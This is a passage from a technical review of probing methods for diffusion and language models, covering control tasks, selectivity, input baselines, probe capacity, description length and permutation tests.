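With η = 0.2, K = 1 and N = 5, Guo and colleagues run 0.36 of the denoising, a saving of 64%. Forecasting from the prompt and the noise, with η = 0, would reduce the fraction to 0.20, plus the small amount of compute needed to run the predictor. To show that the denoiser represents quality, however, its activations must predict quality better than the inputs and the predicted clean image do, and neither Probe-Select nor Diffusion Probe has been compared fairly with these baselines.

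### Possible and impossible events in videos

Esmati and colleagues used inversion to get activations for videos with known labels. Their two main datasets, IntPhys and InfLevel, pair physically possible clips with impossible ones, in which an object might vanish behind a screen or pass through another object. They ran three video generators backwards from each clip towards noise in 100 steps. At every block, they averaged the activations over the whole video and trained a linear probe to tell possible clips from impossible ones.

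Probes on WAN-1.3B, the best of the three generators, averaged 81.27% accuracy when the latents were halfway to pure noise. Probes on V-JEPA 2, a video encoder that learns by predicting missing parts of videos, reached 71.36%. On IntPhys 2, a harder dataset with realistic scenes and moving cameras, probes on all the generators and encoders scored between about 55% and 68%. Probes on the clean latents were at chance on all three datasets. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the denoiser itself constructs the information about plausibility.

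The latents contain that information, since they can be decoded into the videos, but the baseline shows that a linear probe can't extract it. For some of these events, no linear probe could. For example, a screen might rise in front of an object and then drop. The clip is possible if the object is present both before and after, or absent both times, and impossible if it is present only once. As in the earlier example of the black dog and the white cat, the answer depends on a combination of two facts, so a linear probe can stay at 50% accuracy even if it can detect the object perfectly in every frame.

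The denoiser's activations make this combination readable, which is a real contribution. However, a small neural network on the latents might do the same, and so might an untrained denoiser. Jain and Wu could read object positions from an untrained denoiser, so the missing untrained baseline is a serious gap. Esmati and colleagues also found that the activations predict where a simulated ball starts with an R² of at least 0.99, but they report no comparison with the latents, where a ball's position is probably easy to read.

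Another problem is that the latent the denoiser receives at the halfway point has already been through 50 backward steps, each of which uses the network's output. A linear probe on that latent might score well above chance, in which case part of the 81.27% would come from earlier passes through the network.

Reducing the number of backward steps from 100 to 20 lowered accuracy for WAN-1.3B from 0.82 to 0.57, although the videos reconstructed from the recovered noise still looked nearly the same. Esmati and colleagues infer that the information about physics lies in the exact path between video and noise, which large steps follow poorly. In support of this, computing each of the 20 steps more accurately recovered part of the lost accuracy. But more steps also mean more passes through the network before the halfway point. If inversion is slightly less accurate for impossible videos than for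 possible ones, repeated passes could build up a difference that a probe can detect. Probing the latents along both paths would show whether the difference is already there before the halfway pass begins.

Inversion also changes the meaning of the initial-noise baseline, because noise recovered by inversion determines the real video almost completely, while randomly drawn noise contains no information about it. For each generator, a probe on the best block was more than 76% accurate even close to the noise end of the path. That accuracy is much less surprising than it would be after adding random noise of the same strength.

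To find which blocks matter for plausibility, Esmati and colleagues disturbed one block at a time during generation, inverted the resulting videos and scored them with the trained probes. In WAN-1.3B, disturbing blocks 0 to 8 had the largest effect, whereas plausibility was easiest to read at block 22. The researchers suggest that the network establishes physical structure early and makes it readable later. But disturbing an early block also affects every later one, so it would probably make a video look less plausible whatever the early block computes.

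## Control tasks and limits on probe capacity

A control task keeps the probe's input activations but replaces the labels with random ones to show how well the probe can do by memorising, whereas untrained networks and input baselines change the input. Control tasks come from language-model research, where the same words appear in training and test sentences. Image datasets repeat other things, such as prompts, rooms and positions in the grid, so the random labels have to be assigned by whatever the training and test images share.

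### Random tags for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the first contextual layer of ELMo. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, in proportion to the tags' real frequencies. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test sentences counted as an adverb. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag, and it has to guess for words missing from the training data.

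| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it memorised far more of the random tags, although even the linear probe learned most of them. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the large probe's extra accuracy on the real tags may come from its greater capacity.

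The linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that words are easier to identify from the first layer. Identifying the word helps the probe predict the control tags, and it also helps with the real tags because most words nearly always have the same part of speech.

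### What selectivity measures

Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solver of a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights. It returns the tag a word had in training, or the most frequent tag if the word is new. They also point out that the task removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. Choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also learn words by memorising them.

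A second problem is that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the part-of-speech control on the language model GPT-2 with trained and random weights. A linear probe learned 48.75% of the random tags from the trained network and 35.76% from the one with random weights. For a probe with hidden layers, the figures were 69.58% and 45.71%. A probe has to identify a word before it can assign the right tag, and the trained network made words easier to identify.

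Choosing a random-weight baseline instead of a control task can reverse a ranking of probes. Li, Cotterell and Sachan also tested a method that trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens so that GPT-2 itself names the tag. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe, which suggests that it memorised the most. With random weights in GPT-2, however, it seemed by that test to learn the least on its own, scoring 13.1% on the real tags, barely more than always guessing the most common one, while the linear probe scored 38.8%.

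Selectivity is still useful for comparing probes on the same activations, and for showing when a score means little. For example, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained probes to name an object's colour from a language model's activations, and counted a probe as correct if the right colour was among its ten highest-ranked answers. One probe scored 0.824 on the real colours and 0.882 on the control. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could include nearly all of them in its top ten without any information about the object. The colour result failed the same check in all six models.

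A probe on the prompt embedding or the noisy latent can be as selective as a probe on the network's activations, so high selectivity doesn't show that the network computed the concept. The input baselines are therefore still necessary.

### Three control tasks for images

A control task for images can attach its random labels to prompts, to individual images or to positions in the grid. In each case, the test set has to contain the same prompts, images or positions as the training set. Otherwise no probe could predict the random labels better than chance.

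| One random label for each | Test the probe on | High control accuracy shows that the probe can |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | New seeds of the training prompts | Recognise the prompt and recall its label |
| Image | New noise added to the training photographs | Recognise an individual photograph |
| Position in the grid | New images | Tell where in the grid a vector comes from |

Suppose a study generates 50 images for each of 100 prompts, one per seed, then trains a probe on the images from 40 seeds and tests it on those from the other 10. If the probe scores 92% on the real labels and 90% when each prompt is given a random label, recognising prompts would be enough to explain almost all of its accuracy on the real labels, though the probe may not have worked this way. Splitting the data by prompt, as Braunstein and colleagues did, shows whether the probe relied on recognising prompts.

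A control task that gives each image one random label matters when one photograph provides many examples. Zhan and colleagues drew up to 19,238 pairs of regions from 400 training images for each property. If pairs from one photograph were in both the training and validation sets, a probe could recognise the photograph. Several photographs of the same room would cause a similar problem. Zhan and colleagues avoided this in their two indoor datasets by taking the training and validation images from different scenes. Without such a split, a suitable control would assign one random label to each room.

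Control tasks are rare in research on image generators. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) includes one for a ResNet-18 probe that predicts an image's class from intermediate states of its generation. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network much larger than a linear probe. With 30,000 training examples, the probe could fit randomised labels on the training set but could not predict them on the test set. Selectivity ranged from 8 to 88 percentage points across 50 conditions.

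However, the study shuffled the training and test labels separately. No probe could have predicted the shuffled test labels, so selectivity was just accuracy above chance. The control also couldn't detect near-duplicates across the two sets, because the two copies would usually have had different random labels. Detecting them requires giving both copies the same random label.

### Position-only controls

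The most relevant control for probes that predict masks or depth maps assigns a random label to each position. Every image gets the same random map as its label, and the probe is tested on new images. *An analysis of representation similarities in latent diffusion models* (Loos, 2025) gives reason to expect high scores on this control. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a linear probe on the vector at a single position predicted that position's row and column in unseen images with over 90% accuracy at some layers. Position was easiest to predict in the low-resolution middle of the U-Net.

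The U-Net receives no explicit position code. Loos found that position information depended on distance to the nearest border, which suggests it comes from the zeros that convolutions add around the grid. A randomised U-Net has the same padding, so it may also encode position to some extent.

A low score on a random map is weak evidence that position doesn't matter. The average layout of real images is smooth, with objects near the centre and distant things near the top. A probe with only coarse position information could learn such a layout but not a random map.

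A regression on the patch coordinates is a more direct test. With row r and column c, it predicts

ŷ = b + w₁r + w₂c + w₃r² + w₄c² + w₅rc

A position-only baseline with six parameters can represent a blob in the centre or a floor that recedes upwards, even though it never receives the image. A more flexible version predicts the average training label at each position. If this average had explained 30% of the variation in depth in Chen and colleagues' study, at least 48 of the 78 percentage points that their probe explained would have required information about the particular image.

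The same idea applies to pairs of regions. Zhan and colleagues report an AUC of 99.6% for telling which of two regions is farther away, and their only baseline is a random guess at 50%. In photographs of rooms, the region higher in the picture is often the farther one. A probe given only the centres of the two regions would show how much of the 99.6% requires information beyond their positions.

### Labels that follow a sequence

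Denoising steps also have an order, and two 2026 studies of language models and similar networks show how to design controls for ordered data. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks on sequences of brackets and probed them for the number of brackets still open at each point. Position partly predicts this number, because the first few positions can't be deeply nested. Jiang therefore retrained the probe after giving each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence, which preserved how the labels change from one position to the next.

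With 11 possible depths, random guessing scores 9.1%. Over ten shuffles and three trained models, the control probes scored between 24.2% and 24.3%, the same as predicting depth from position alone. The real probes reached 100%. A control that ignored order could have hidden how much position contributes to the score.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed the activations of language models that were writing out their reasoning. The probes predicted whether copying an activation vector into a second run, where the model answers immediately, would produce the correct answer. Copying succeeded more often for vectors from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by estimating each vector's position.

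Two controls were used to estimate how much position contributes to a probe's score. The first assigns one fixed random label to all vectors at a position, so a probe can predict the label only from position. The second shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, which breaks their link with the question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC over 25 tasks was 0.836 with the real labels, 0.615 with the first control and 0.552 with the second. The second control better estimates position's contribution because it keeps the real success rate at each position. The control probes reused the penalty chosen for the real probes, so tuning them separately might have raised their scores somewhat.

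Both designs carry over to denoising. Suppose we train a single probe on activations from all 50 steps to predict whether a dog is already visible in the predicted clean image. A dog is almost never visible at step 1 and usually is by step 50, and the denoiser receives the noise level as an input, so the probe could do well by inferring only the step. Training it on labels shuffled among images within each step would measure how accurate it can be from the step alone. Training a separate probe for each step, as Chen and colleagues did, removes this clue.

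If the label describes the finished image, it is the same at every step, so it is better to shuffle labels between whole trajectories. With 600 images and 50 steps, a probe has 30,000 training examples but only 600 independent labels. Each image should receive one label from another image and keep it for all 50 steps. Shuffling separately at each step would give an image contradictory labels, which are harder to memorise than the real ones, and would make the probe look more selective than it is. All steps of an image should also be on the same side of the train-test split, as Mehrafarin and Konstas ensured for their questions. For depth maps, shuffling means exchanging whole maps between images.

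The same kind of shuffle can isolate the prompt's effect. If Guo and colleagues had shuffled the quality scores among the five images for each caption and retrained their probe, any correlation that remained would have come from the caption.

Shuffling doesn't reveal shortcuts in the input, because it also breaks the link between those shortcuts and the labels. In another task, Jiang probed for the type of the innermost open bracket at selected positions. Probes that received only the position or the current bracket scored about 50%, which is chance. A probe that received counts of the brackets so far scored 75%, so Jiang built a second test set in which the counts didn't predict the bracket type. For a denoiser, the equivalent check is a probe on the noisy latent or the prompt embedding.

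### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows when a linear probe can memorise arbitrary labels. Take N points with d numbers each, in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent. There are 2^N ways to give each point one of two labels. A plane through the origin can separate the two classes in

C(N, d) = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} (N−1 choose k)

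of these labellings. If N is at most d, that is all of them. If N is 2d, it is exactly half. A constant term in the probe acts like one more dimension.

For example, with four points in a plane, d is 3 including the constant term, and the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. For the corners of a square, the two exceptions give opposite corners the same label. The earlier example of the black dog and the white cat had this structure, which is why no linear probe could solve it.

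A flattened Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 numbers, so a linear probe can fit any labels on 1,000 images if the latents are in general position. Noisy latents almost surely are, because the added noise is continuous and independent in every entry. The probe can still fit nearly all random labellings of 32,000 images, but the share drops abruptly to half at about 32,768 images and to almost none at 33,500.

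A layer with 16 × 16 positions and 1,280 numbers per position allows three kinds of probe with very different capacities. The table assumes 246 training images, the number Chen and colleagues used.

| Probe on the layer | Numbers per example | Training examples | Can it fit random labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened | 327,680 | 246 | Yes, any |
| Averaged over positions | 1,280 | 246 | Yes, any |
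| One position at a time | 1,280 | 62,976 | Almost never, if positions are independent |

Averaging reduces the number of weights by a factor of 256 but still leaves more than five for every image. The per-position probe is far more constrained. It has 1,280 × 2 weights, but only the difference between its two weight vectors affects the decision, which leaves 1,281 adjustable numbers including the constant. If every position had an independent random label, a least-squares probe would classify only about 56% of its training positions correctly.

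Neighbouring positions are not independent, so 62,976 overstates the number of independent examples. With more than 2,562 independent examples, or about 10 per image, the probe could no longer fit half of all random labellings. A 16 × 16 grid probably provides more than 10, unless most of the image is plain background.

A probe's ability to fit random labels doesn't by itself inflate its test score. If the test images share nothing with the training images, memorising the training labels can't help, and overfitting usually lowers the score. Overfitting then mainly weakens the input baseline, as in the earlier example of a probe trained on 246 flattened latents. Comparing that baseline with a per-position probe on the activations would overstate the denoiser's contribution.

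### Penalties, larger probes and description length

Cover's theorem is only about whether a separating plane exists. A penalty on large weights steers training away from some of these planes, so a penalised probe can memorise less than its number of weights suggests. Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting their probes. Weight penalties, fewer training sentences, smaller hidden layers and low-rank weight matrices could each raise selectivity at some settings without much loss of accuracy. Dropout and early stopping didn't help reliably.

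Training on fewer sentences worked for parts of speech because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise thousands of words. It worked badly for the harder grammatical task of finding the word that each word depends on, because it considerably reduced accuracy on the real task.

Another option is to compress the input before probing. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) multiplied a language model's activations by a fixed random matrix that reduced them to 64 numbers. Doing this to both the noisy latent and the diffusion model's activations would give their probes equal numbers of weights. But for a noisy latent, averaging over blocks is usually better, because it cancels noise while a random matrix mixes it in.

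Pimentel and colleagues advise using the most accurate probe, which is reasonable when the question is whether the information is present. When the question is whether the denoiser made the information easier to read, a larger probe is useful only when compared with an equally large probe on the inputs. Reporting results for several probe sizes avoids having to choose one. Sometimes size makes little difference, as in Sanghavi's vision transformer, where adding a hidden layer didn't improve the probe.

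In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring description length, which combines a probe's accuracy with the effort of learning it. Imagine that two people have the same activations but only one has the labels, and that person wants to send them using as few bits as possible. In the online version of the method, the sender divides the labels into blocks. The first block has n₁ labels, and with K classes it costs log₂ K bits per label. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the second, retrain on both blocks to encode the third, and so on. The total is

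L = n₁ · log₂ K − Σ_i Σ_{j in block i+1} log₂ p_i(y_j | h_j)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing to encode.

Suppose 1,000 images with two equally common labels are split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first block needs 1 bit per image. If the probe's log loss on the other three is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 bits per image, the total is 100 + 80 + 120 + 240 = 540 bits. A second layer with losses of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4 needs 600 bits. An ordinary comparison would rate the layers the same because their final losses are equal, but the probe learned faster on the first. Labels that the probe can't predict need at least 1,000 bits on average. Memorising random labels for words or prompts takes many examples, so it also gives a long description, even if the probe eventually succeeds.

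Description length sums a learning curve into one number, so it can't show whether the gap between activations and inputs closes as the number of images grows. Studies should therefore also report the curve. The blocks should consist of whole images, because a probe could otherwise predict a position's label from neighbouring positions in an earlier block.

### Searching over layers and noise levels

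Trying many layers and noise levels gives a probe extra capacity that its number of weights doesn't reflect. For each of seven properties, Zhan and colleagues tested 2,800 combinations of 50 noise levels, 8 U-Net layers and 7 penalties on Stable Diffusion, then refined the penalty. They chose the best combination on 100 validation images and scored it on separate test images.

The separate test set is essential. Suppose a researcher trained 400 useless probes, one for each combination of layer and noise level, and scored them all on the same 100 images with balanced yes-or-no labels. Each score would have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores were independent, the best would be about 65%, three standard deviations above the mean. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) calls results chosen this way, after scoring every item, a "post hoc upper envelope".

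In the study by Zhan and colleagues, the search doesn't seem to have inflated the scores. The AUC changed by less than 0.1 points on average between the validation and test images, with individual changes from −2.5 to +2.1. Neighbouring noise levels gave nearly the same results, so the search contained far fewer than 2,800 independent attempts. One layer in the upsampling half of the U-Net was best for all seven properties, while the best noise level ranged from 20 to 360.

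Scoring on a separate test set removes gains that came from luck in the search, but a larger search can still find activations that suit the property better. The search for Stable Diffusion covered 400 sets of activations, ten times as many as the search for DINOv2, which has 40 layers and no noise levels. On four of the seven properties, the two models differed by at most 0.4 points on the test set, so their ranking on those properties could depend on the size of the search.

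Baselines should be tuned as carefully as the main probe. The layer, noise level and penalty should be chosen separately for an untrained network, and the noise level, block size and penalty separately for a probe on the noisy latent. For depth, Zhan and colleagues selected noise level 60, at which the latent is about 0.97·x_0 + 0.24·ε. This latent still contains nearly all of the photograph, so a baseline that uses it could be strong, and testing that baseline only at a noisier level would be unfair.

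The "best layer" can also be arbitrary. In the bracket task, Jiang found that probes scored exactly 100% at two to four consecutive layers of every network, so random differences between training runs decided which layer ranked first. In one network, removing the probe's direction reduced performance by 12% to 14% at one of the tied layers and not at all at the next. Jiang therefore reports the earliest layer within half a point of the maximum.

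### Permutation tests and retraining

There are two ways to use shuffled labels. A permutation test keeps the finished predictions and compares them with shuffled labels, as Braunstein and colleagues did with their ratings of nouns. This tests whether the match between predictions and labels could be due to chance, but not what the probe could have memorised. The other way is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels, which shows what the whole procedure produces when the labels carry no information about the activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* does this, shuffling only the training labels and testing on the real ones.

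With either method, the shuffle has to move dependent examples together. Suppose a probe predicts a balanced yes-or-no label at 256 positions in each of 371 test images. If all positions were independent, a useless probe's accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.16 points. If its answers within each image were all right or all wrong, the standard deviation would be 2.6 points. Shuffling single positions treats them as independent, which can make a trivial result look significant. Exchanging whole label maps between images avoids this.

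One retrained control isn't enough to judge a small difference. If b of m shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

With ten label shuffles, a permutation test's p-value can't fall below 0.09, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its results with two controls, random labels and random directions in a language model's activations, and divides each difference by that control's spread. The two controls differed more in spread than in average, so subtracting the averages alone would have missed most of the difference between them.

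If the real probe came from a search over layers and noise levels, each retraining has to repeat the search. Zhan and colleagues searched 2,800 combinations, so 19 shuffles would require 53,200 additional fits per property. The activations need to be computed only once, and the shuffles can run in parallel.
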